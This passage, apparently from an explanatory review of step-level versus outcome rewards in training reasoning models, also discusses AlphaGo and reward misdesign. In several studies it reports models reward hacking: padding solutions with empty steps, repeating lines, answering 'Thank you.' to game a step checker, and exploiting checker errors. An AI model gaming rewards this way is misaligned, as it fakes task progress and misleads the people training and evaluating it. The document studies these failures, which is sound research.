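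Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for a narrower judgment, which was to mark the first "major mistake", meaning a step that stated something incorrect or made the correct solution unreachable unless the model undid it. The second criterion resembles regret because it concerns how the step changes the solver's position. A true but useless step was acceptable, so these labels gave no credit for progress.

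The two teams also showed annotators different material. Uesato and colleagues gave them a reference solution and at first asked them to rewrite the mistaken step. The team stopped asking for rewrites partly because they tended to follow the reference solution even when the model had taken a different valid approach. Lightman and colleagues showed annotators the correct answer but no solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

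### When outcome labels are enough in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not require far more data than learning from feedback on each step, even though one number has to account for a whole sequence of steps. Their theorem applies to learning from a fixed set of recordings, each with H steps and a total reward.

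The method looks for a reward for each step such that the rewards in a recording add up to its total. It chooses the function r that minimises

Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − total reward)²,

where the outer sum runs over all n recordings. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use r. With probability 1 − δ, the error in predicting a new policy's return is at most

constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

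where M is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C measures how well the recordings cover what the new policy would do. For each state and action, divide how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action by how often the recordings do. C is the largest of these ratios.

For example, suppose a task has twenty steps with two options each. The recordings come from a policy that chooses at random, while the new policy always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't affect later states, the recordings contain the new policy's action half the time at each step, so C is 2. But they contain its whole sequence only about once in a million attempts. Earlier analyses generally relied on coverage of whole sequences, for which the ratio would be about a million.

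The theorem is hard to prove because errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might be too high by 1 early on and too low by 1 later, which leaves every recorded total correct. A new policy might then combine the overrated early steps with different later ones, and its total could be wrong. Jia and colleagues show that this error is limited if many recordings pass through the same states. Each beginning then appears with many different endings, and the totals only come out right if all the beginnings that lead to a state are off by about the same amount. Such an error acts like potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best.

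The proof also covers comparisons between whole recordings under the Bradley-Terry model, though the bound then grows exponentially with the range of the total reward.

Written reasoning does not fit the favourable case. A language model's state normally includes all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The researchers acknowledge that covering states and actions is essentially the same as covering whole sequences here. In the twenty-step example, C would go back up to about a million. The theorem is more useful for something like a robot, which can reach the same position by many routes.

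The theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome. Human judgments of reasoning steps don't add up this way, since the loaf solution has a wrong step and a perfect outcome. Even unlimited outcome labels wouldn't necessarily show which steps people consider sound.

Finally, outcome labels can be "enough" and still require considerably more data than step labels. The theorem ignores factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, and its bound implies that the data needed could grow with the cube of H. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels of roughly n/ln n on chains of n steps with no redundant steps. For 20 steps this is a factor of about 6.7, which matches the paper's experiment and is compatible with the theorem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that agents collecting their own data can learn some problems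 easily with step rewards but not with outcomes alone. Intermediate options include labelling every few steps, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls partial supervision.

If a program can check answers, outcomes can be turned into step rewards. A model finishes a solution many times from a given step, and the share of correct answers estimates Q, the expected return after that step. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage under any policy leaves the best policy unchanged, but that rewarding it by Q can produce a worse one. Adding up Q over a solution leads to the double counting that Knox and Stone warned about.

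### Training step checkers on outcomes

Human step labels are expensive, and estimating Q by repeatedly finishing solutions takes a lot of computation. The estimate also measures something slightly different from correctness, because a model may still reach the right answer after a wrong step. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both with TIPS, a system in which a language model is trained on outcome labels alone to check steps.

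The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, and reasons about them in writing. It then labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. Checking the steps carefully should help the model judge the answer, so rewarding correct predictions should also reinforce careful checking.

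ProcessBench tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines performance on flawed and correct solutions, with a maximum of 100.

| Checker | Labels used in training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on OpenAI's step labels | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Estimates from finished solutions and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
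| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted only | None for this task | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None for this task | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted only | None for this task | 87.9 |

This doesn't show that outcome labels are better than human step labels, because the checker trained on human labels uses an older model and gives scores without first reasoning in writing. A fair test would be to train the same reasoning model on both kinds of labels, but Fan and colleagues don't report one.

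Their controls do show that written reasoning matters. A version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related model, improved by only 0.7 points when it gave labels without reasoning beforehand, compared with 13.9 points for the version that reasoned. Training the same model to solve problems instead of checking them lowered its ProcessBench score by a point, so the gain doesn't come from getting better at mathematics in general.

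The researchers also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that

information about the steps ≥ difficulty − error − looseness.

The left side is how much information the written reasoning adds about which steps are correct, beyond what the model could tell before reasoning. Difficulty is how uncertain the verdict was before reasoning, error is the uncertainty implied by the model's rate of wrong verdicts, and looseness is how uncertain the outcome would still be if the correctness of every step were known. If the verdict starts as an even bet (1 bit), the model is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and looseness is 0.1 bits, then the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

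This guarantee is weak. The verdict has only two possible values, so the bound can never exceed 1 bit, while finding the first error in a ten-step solution can take more than 3 bits. The theorem helps explain why some step checking should emerge, but not why TIPS locates errors so well.

The method can also fail in the way the theory suggests. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its step checking peaked early and then got worse. They think it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. Gains were smaller on tasks where an AI agent uses tools. On these, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, so there may be no obviously wrong step to find.

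The Instruct version sometimes located the first error correctly but explained it inaccurately. Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined 60 of its judgments. It located the first error correctly in 47, and its explanation was also accurate in 38 of those.

TIPS training made Qwen3-4B-Thinking better at finding errors but only slightly better at choosing solutions. When the model picked one of eight solutions to each problem, its accuracy across five problem sets rose from 72.8% to 73.3%. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 78.1%.

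Checkers trained on human step labels have also generalised poorly to harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) notes that, on problems beyond GSM8K and MATH, existing process reward models typically did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. In Fan and colleagues' results, the checker trained on OpenAI's labels scored 68.2 on grade-school problems but 44.3, its lowest score, on OmniMath. The best TIPS checker scored 89.5 and 80.0 on the same two sets.

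Another approach is to replace the judge with a program where possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step checker brings back the risk of reward hacking that answer checking had removed, and proposes checking steps against fixed rules instead. It also describes recent work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools, which avoids human labels without relying only on outcomes. The risk of reward hacking is greatest when a model trains directly against step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a model can learn to exploit the checker's errors without reasoning any better.

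## Step rewards inside reinforcement learning for reasoning

OpenAI's researchers used their step scores only to choose among finished solutions. If the scores become the training reward, the model can change what it writes to get more reward. What a score measures and how training adds the scores up then matter much more.

Suppose a model writes a five-step solution, and its success rates when continuing from each step are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. A progress reward is the change in success rate after each step, so the second step gets +0.3, the third 0, the fourth −0.1 and the fifth +0.5. These rewards add up to 0.7, the last rate minus the first, because the rates in between cancel, as potentials do in reward shaping.

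A checker that scores correctness might give 0.95 to each true step, including the useless third one, and 0.1 to the mistaken fourth. The five steps total 3.9. If the model then restates its last line ten times, each true restatement adds another 0.95. Adding up the success rates themselves also rewards this repetition.

| Reward | Total for the five steps | Total after ten restatements |
|---|---|---|
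| Changes in the success rate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sum of correctness scores | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Sum of success rates | 2.5 | 11.5 |

### Measuring progress with a second model

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, trained language models on progress rewards, but measured the progress with a second policy, the prover. The prover takes over after each step and tries to finish the solution. A step's reward depends on how much it changes the prover's chance of success, and the model also keeps its ordinary reward for right answers. In training, each step gets

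credit = Q(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a),

where Q is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, A_prover is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of the progress reward.

The prover has to differ from the model in training. On average, Q has the same effect on the update as the model's own advantage A, as in the argument for COACH. If the model is its own prover, the credit therefore amounts to A + αA, or (1 + α)A, which makes the update larger but leaves its direction the same as in training on outcomes alone.

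The formula also leaves out the progress that later steps make. If it included that progress, the changes would sum to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step, and the prover would again drop out on average. The method therefore counts progress only one step ahead, much as TAMER does, and uses the outcome for everything later. For the same reason, the theorem about potentials doesn't cover it, so a step that helps the prover but not the model can still receive credit.

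A prover's success rate doesn't distinguish good steps from bad if the prover is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds, whatever the step. Setlur and colleagues often used the model's own best of K attempts as the prover. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a perfect check picks out a right answer whenever there is one, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how much one helpful step raises that probability.

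| Effect of the step on the model's own success rate | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| From 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

The strongest prover gives the clearest signal on the hard problem but almost none on the easier one. When the researchers used these scores to guide a small model's search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

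They also prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps the model might take, and falls if the prover and the model rank those steps in conflicting ways. Razin and colleagues' result about reward variance has a similar logic. A prover can have high-variance advantages and avoid conflicting with the model's ranking even if it is worse at the task than the model it helps to train.

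The main training experiments used two sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open language models, on MATH problems. With progress rewards, both sizes ended up over 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one reached the same accuracy about six times as fast. That speed-up is measured in training iterations, so it appears to leave out the sampling needed to build the progress checker beforehand. The smaller model was the best prover for both sizes, although the models in training soon overtook it.

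Outcome training penalizes every step of a failed solution, while progress rewards can still reinforce a good beginning, which should help the model find new solutions. Combined with search, the model trained on progress rewards solved some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. When the researchers rewarded steps by a strong prover's success rate instead of by the change in that rate, models learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem from there, so rephrasing earned nearly the full reward.

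### Paying for empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems, simply adding step scores to the reward for a right answer.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answers | 30.6% |
| Right answers plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
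| Right answers plus bounded step scores | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first pass through the data, before the damage got worse. The model had learned to write many short steps, such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 but did nothing to solve the problem. Later in the same answer it wrote an emoji and "Step nothing". The checker gave these low scores, but the scores were summed, so even a step scored at 0.13 increased the total.

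The reward always included 5 points for a correct answer, but each step could earn up to 1 point, so six empty steps scored at 0.9 each were worth more than a correct answer.

The step labels probably contributed. A larger model continued each partial solution eight times, and the step counted as correct if any continuation succeeded. If that model succeeds 20% of the time from a given point, a step that adds nothing at that point will still be labeled correct 83% of the time.

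Gao and colleagues bounded the scores in two ways. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps get no reward and bad steps get a negative one. The second subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. Summing these differences from any step onwards cancels the later scores and leaves only that step's original score, so extra steps don't increase the total reward.

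Making both changes fixed the training, but the gain over rewarding only right answers was just 0.9 points. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so a difference of this size could be partly due to chance. But nearly every measure improved across six models, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

Models also repeat themselves for step rewards outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned reward when its critiques of answers resembled human critiques. Late in training, it produced the same critique over and over, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

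### DeepSeek's reasons for leaving step scores out

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of the best-known reasoning models, without step rewards. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model learned from programs that checked its final answer and the format of its response. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gives three reasons for abandoning them:

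- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
- A learned checker inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

The company still found such models good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, which fits OpenAI's results. But it concluded that in large-scale training their benefits were small compared with the extra computation they required.

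This is strong evidence that a capable model can learn to reason without step rewards. It is weaker evidence that step rewards can't help, because DeepSeek gives no results for the failed runs and cautions that they don't rule the approach out. The first two reasons are also weaker for tasks with natural steps that a program can check.

Outcome rewards also had limits. DeepSeek's earlier models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on AIME problems when trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' limited capacity and doesn't report whether better-shaped rewards would have helped.

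### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025, *Stop Summation*) attribute much of the reward hacking to summing step rewards. People who use step scores to choose among solutions often judge each solution by its lowest score, and Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule in training. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero.

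Here is how this changes the credit in a solution with a sound plan and a wrong calculation:

| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Set up the equation | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Calculate wrongly | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| State the conclusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the return is the sum of the step rewards, the plan gets the most credit even though the solution fails. Models trained this way learned to write plans and never solve the problem. When the return is the lowest step reward instead, padding a solution with true but useless steps can't raise it.

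The researchers trained a checker on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train three Qwen models. Training of the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, collapsed after 25 updates when step scores were summed. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for over 200 updates and matched the accuracy of training on right answers with about 30% as many updates.

Without any answer checks, however, the worst-step rule only delayed reward hacking. At update 270, the step reward jumped and accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The checker scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these replies high scores as harmless openings. Because the rule rewarded responses for having no bad steps, the model could earn a high reward most easily by not attempting the problem.

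Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems prevented this. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Right answers only | Step scores plus some right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

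The largest figure, 53.3%, depends heavily on one contest with only 40 problems. Without that contest, the combined reward beats rewarding only right answers by less than a point for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the other two models, the lead is still over three points, so the combination probably helps. All the figures come from the best version saved during training, which makes a method that later breaks down look better than it is.

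### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* gives the answer check more control. It builds on GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a problem if every solution in the group is wrong, because all the advantages are zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will produce eight wrong solutions in a row about two thirds of the time. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every solution in the group was wrong on 46% of MATH problems before training and 40% after one pass through the data. On a harder set, the figures were 83% and 78%.

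VeriGate uses step scores to shape the reward only on problems where the true reward gives no guidance. When a problem has both right and wrong answers, it ignores the step scores and trains on whether each answer is right.

The gate matters most when the step reward is bad. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of its step scores, with no gate to check the answer, gave 31% accuracy on GSM8K. Adding the gate raised accuracy to 71%, the same as outcome training. The 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well on that test without the gate as with it (92.0% against 92.3%), so the harm from omitting the gate also depends on the model being trained.

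VeriGate's reported gain over outcome training is about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. These figures average relative improvements, which become large when a score starts near zero. Average accuracy over the six test sets rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Much of the smaller model's gain came from one competition set, where accuracy rose from 15% to 28%.

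A second step checker, not used in training, tests whether the reasoning improved. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on products alone scored 0.51 with the checker used in its training but only 0.03 with the second. VeriGate's model scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Training on products alone had evidently taught the model to score well with one particular checker. Yet both models got under 2% of the answers right, so VeriGate's higher score with the second checker did not come with more correct solutions here.

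VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own and all later scores, the kind of sum that failed for Cheng and colleagues. It includes a proof that raising or rescaling all the scores for a problem by the same amount gains nothing. A solution can still gain from padding, because extra steps raise its totals and not those of the other solutions. The gate limits this problem by making padding worthless whenever the sampled answers differ in correctness.

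### Comparing steps with a known solution

Step rewards don't need a learned checker if a program can compare the steps with a worked solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) used this method to train a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched the reference solution. Solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference lost some reward.

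| Weight of the process reward | Weight of the outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

The model did best here without a separate reward for the answer. But the references contain the calculations that lead to the answer, so this process reward provides more information about the objective than an answer check. The result doesn't show that a learned step checker could safely replace the outcome reward.

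Better answers did not come with better reasoning either. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome training and 60% for the mixture with a 0.9 process weight. The process-trained model's solutions also deviated most from the reference length, despite the penalty, and often repeated steps. According to the paper's abstract, however, process training produces more valid steps. The dip at a process weight of 0.1 may come from a conflict between the two rewards, as Palandye and colleagues suggest, or from variation between training runs.

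### When step rewards helped

The results look contradictory until we separate what the scores measured from how training combined them.

| Source | What a step's score measured | How training combined the scores | Role of the outcome | Result compared with outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | Change in a prover's success rate | Each step got its own score | Always included | Clearly better |
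| Gao and colleagues | Correctness | Sum | Included, but padding could outweigh it | Much worse |
| Gao and colleagues | Correctness | Bounded | Always included | Slightly better |
| Cheng and colleagues | Correctness | Worst step | None | About equal, then reward hacking |
| Cheng and colleagues | Correctness | Worst step | Included for a tenth of problems | Better |
| *VeriGate* | Correctness | Product | None | Much worse for the smaller model |
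| *VeriGate* | Correctness | Sum of later scores, compared within a group | Replaced step scores when answers differed | Slightly better |
| Palandye and colleagues | Match with a reference solution | Average | None | Better answers, less valid reasoning |

Learned step scores gave lasting gains only where the outcome could override them and extra steps brought little or no benefit. Including the outcome was not enough if the model could get more reward by padding, and preventing padding was not enough either, as the "Thank you." replies show. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, which fail often enough to need step scores.

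### Long tasks with rare successes

The case for step rewards should be stronger for agents on long tasks. An agent that completes each part of a task with probability 0.8 finishes a ten-part task about 11% of the time, but a fifty-part task only about once in 70,000 attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) likewise finds that the number of attempts needed with outcome rewards alone grows exponentially with task length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, treats assigning credit to steps as the field's central technical problem. Most of the methods it covers try to get step rewards without human step labels.

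Some of the new methods are designed so that the final outcome still determines the objective. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) turns a reward for success into a reward for progress, proves that the best policy for the progress reward is also best for the original one, and uses both in training. *HIPIF* (2026) credits the final result to every step and subtracts penalties for bad subgoals and for repeating an action without making progress, so the agent can't earn anything by adding steps.

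*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the worked example. Its agents inspect images, use tools and store what they find, sometimes many actions before they need it. Each task has a hidden map of subgoals and their dependencies. After every action, a program checks which subgoals the agent has met. The reward is the change in the share of subgoals met, minus a penalty for errors.

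If a task has ten equal subgoals and the agent meets one of them on the fifth of twenty actions, rewarding the change in the running total gives it 0.1 once. Rewarding the running total itself would give it 0.1 on each of the sixteen actions from the fifth onward, or 1.6 in all. When the reward is the change, losing a subgoal and regaining it adds no net reward, so the agent can't gain from the kind of loop that the bicycle's designers created.

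A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way met every subgoal on 60.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 48.5% for outcome training. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 20.5% and 15.5%. The method also changes how training compares actions, so the reward may not account for the whole gain. In a direct test on 500 other tasks, rewarding the change did better than rewarding the running total by 3.2 percentage points, or 16 tasks, and chance could explain much of that difference.

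This reward counts the final answer as just one subgoal, so an agent that meets nine of ten subgoals and then answers wrongly still earns most of the reward. This is less risky than with a learned checker, because the program verifies each subgoal against stored evidence. This approach requires a designer who knows the subgoals in advance and can write a test for each.

Without such tests, an agent can learn to show the rewarded behaviour without answering correctly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned reward for behaviour typical of good agents, such as well-formatted answers that appeared to rest on evidence. Reward and accuracy rose together at first, but later the reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length of the agent's output didn't help, which suggests that the reward itself was the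 cause.

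## Go and hand-written rewards: the teacher's strategy as the standard

An agent rewarded for acting the way good agents usually act can meet that standard and still answer wrongly. A related problem is that evaluators who judge an agent's steps by how they would do the task themselves may discourage a better strategy that they don't know. The Breakout demonstrations discouraged tunnelling through the wall because the expert never did it.

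Go is a good test case for this because experts share strong views about how to play, and the result of a game independently shows who played better.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

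The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. According to an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, the move "goes against all conventional teaching".

Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's creative moves in this game surprised the expert commentators. The next day, Michael Redmond, one of those commentators and a professional of the highest rank, told the American Go E-Journal that move 37 "really took me by surprise" and had probably surprised Lee too. Despite his surprise, Redmond was by then calling AlphaGo's play "exquisite".

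Evidence that the move was good comes from KataGo, a later Go program. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo recommends one other exchange of moves and then the same shoulder hit. AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence, since Redmond thought Lee still had a good chance until the middle of the game. People can also find such moves. Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won.

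AlphaGo had itself started by imitating people. As Silver (2016) describes, its network first learned to predict expert moves, then played against itself to get better at winning. During a game, AlphaGo also searched ahead. At each point the search explores the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result the search has estimated for the move, P is the probability the network gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant.

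Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.3 and another 0.0001. After 100 tries, 50 of them on the likely move, the second term is 0.059c for that move and 0.001c for the unlikely one, so the search ignores the unlikely move. After 10,000 tries, 5,000 of them on the likely move, the terms are 0.006c and 0.010c. If the estimated results are similar, the search now tries the unlikely move, and further tries depend increasingly on Q. Redmond gives a similar account of move 37, which was at the edge of AlphaGo's search until further analysis moved it to the top. Human habits affected where the program looked first but didn't count in a move's favor in the final evaluation.

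### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network learned to predict the winner and to choose the moves that its search chose. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds stronger moves than the network alone, so copying it improves the network, which in turn improves the search.

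After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it against earlier versions on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Network first learned to predict human moves | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Similar to AlphaGo Fan | 3,739 |
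| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Training started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | None | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result is weak evidence about the effect of training on human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better type of network. In separate tests, the two main changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 Elo points, together making up most of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

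AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same type of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero. Master lost to Zero by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-written descriptions of the board, and Silver and colleagues don't report how long it trained, so its human starting point may explain only part of the difference.

A control network of the same design as the three-day version learned from human games to predict the players' moves and, with much less weight, the winner. It played better than the three-day version at first but fell behind within 24 hours. The table shows how well each network predicted professional games.

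| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught networks were worse at predicting what professionals would play but better at predicting who would win. The control had learned from amateur games, so its weaker play isn't surprising. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences, though in some corners of the board it came to prefer previously unknown variations.

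All of this evidence is about imitation. None of these programs learned from people approving or rejecting individual moves, so we can only infer what such approval would have done in Go. Evaluators who approved only the moves they would have played would have favoured the control network over the stronger three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Real evaluators would probably do better, because they can recognise good moves they wouldn't have thought of. But they would have to recognise them before seeing the rest of the game, and it's unclear how many professionals would have approved move 37 at that point.

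Approval might still have helped a beginner. The control's early lead suggests that human habits are a good guide to the basics. The larger AlphaGo Zero network also predicted human moves better than the smaller one, so stronger play isn't always less humanlike.

### Rewarding good driving habits

There is more direct evidence about people who write reward functions by hand. They have to decide which behaviour deserves credit, though they don't judge an agent's behaviour clip by clip. The standard advice, which Sutton and Barto give in their textbook on reinforcement learning, is to reward what you want done and not how to do it.

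Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked 19 papers on training self-driving cars with reinforcement learning. They judged that 13 clearly rewarded ways of driving as well as results, and that two more arguably did. The rewarded habits included staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, not changing lanes and passing other vehicles. (Passing was the goal in Enduro, but on a road it is only a way of getting somewhere.)

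These habits are sensible, but each can be wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one of the papers, about a racing game, the researchers reported that their car didn't take the best line, partly because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, corresponding with most of the researchers. Eight clearly used shaping. None of the eight described which part of the reward was shaping and which part was the goal, or discussed whether the shaping would change the best policy.

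For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. If a car earned 1 point per 100 metres and lost 10 points for a crash, crashing after five kilometres would earn 40 points, while staying parked would earn nothing.

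The other two functions ranked the outcomes correctly but still tolerated far too many crashes. Under all nine, a car that crashed as often per kilometre as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old would earn more than one that never left its parking space. (One of the nine was for the racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

The researchers acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping is partly subjective, because nobody had written down the true objective. The crash comparison doesn't depend on that judgment.

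### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reused the hungry and thirsty agent of Singh and colleagues. The task had a known objective, which was for the agent to be not hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. They asked 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for it. Each person had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

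None of the 30 participants needed shaping, because every available algorithm could learn from the objective itself, but 29 used it. Sixteen submitted a reward whose best policy did not match the objective in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the failures appeared only when food and water were far apart.

Most participants chose the numbers by ranking how good each state seemed. The table compares one such reward with the best one Singh and colleagues found for a never-ending version of the task.

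| Agent's state | Best reward from Singh and colleagues | One expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |

The best policy under the expert's ranking is to stay at the water, drinking, and never eat, even though the ranking sounds reasonable. A hungry agent earns 0.3 for each step on which it isn't thirsty. If it leaves for food nine steps away, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, so it will be thirsty before it arrives about 61% of the time. It then can't eat, and loses 1 point per step until it gets back to the water. The reward from Singh and colleagues also favours drinking, but it never gives a hungry agent a positive reward.

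Only about 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by praise and punishment. The format of Booth and colleagues' study may have encouraged it, because participants could only attach a number to a state. They could not reward the agent for reaching the water and subtract the same amount when it left, as potential-based shaping would.

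The experts also tended to fit their rewards to one learner. Of 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This matched Booth and colleagues' earlier computer experiments, which tested 5,196 reward functions with a simple learner. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely reshuffled the functions' ranking (rank correlation 0.07). So even useful shaping may stop helping when the learner changes.

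The task was small and artificial, and an hour is a short time, but the experts had been given a simple objective. A later paper, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), proposes a way to measure how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. This could catch a mistake like the drinking agent, but not a preference for a familiar strategy over a better one, because the reward function is judged against that person's preferences.

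### R1-Zero and human reasoning

DeepSeek had a similar worry about language models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it trained R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning because it hypothesised that human reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores.

R1-Zero's large gain on competition problems shows that a model can improve a great deal without human examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that the model began to check its own work and reconsider its approach without being told to. But these results don't show that human examples would have held it back. Testing that would require a second model with the same starting point and the same reinforcement learning, plus human examples. R1-Zero also started with more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, because its base model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing.

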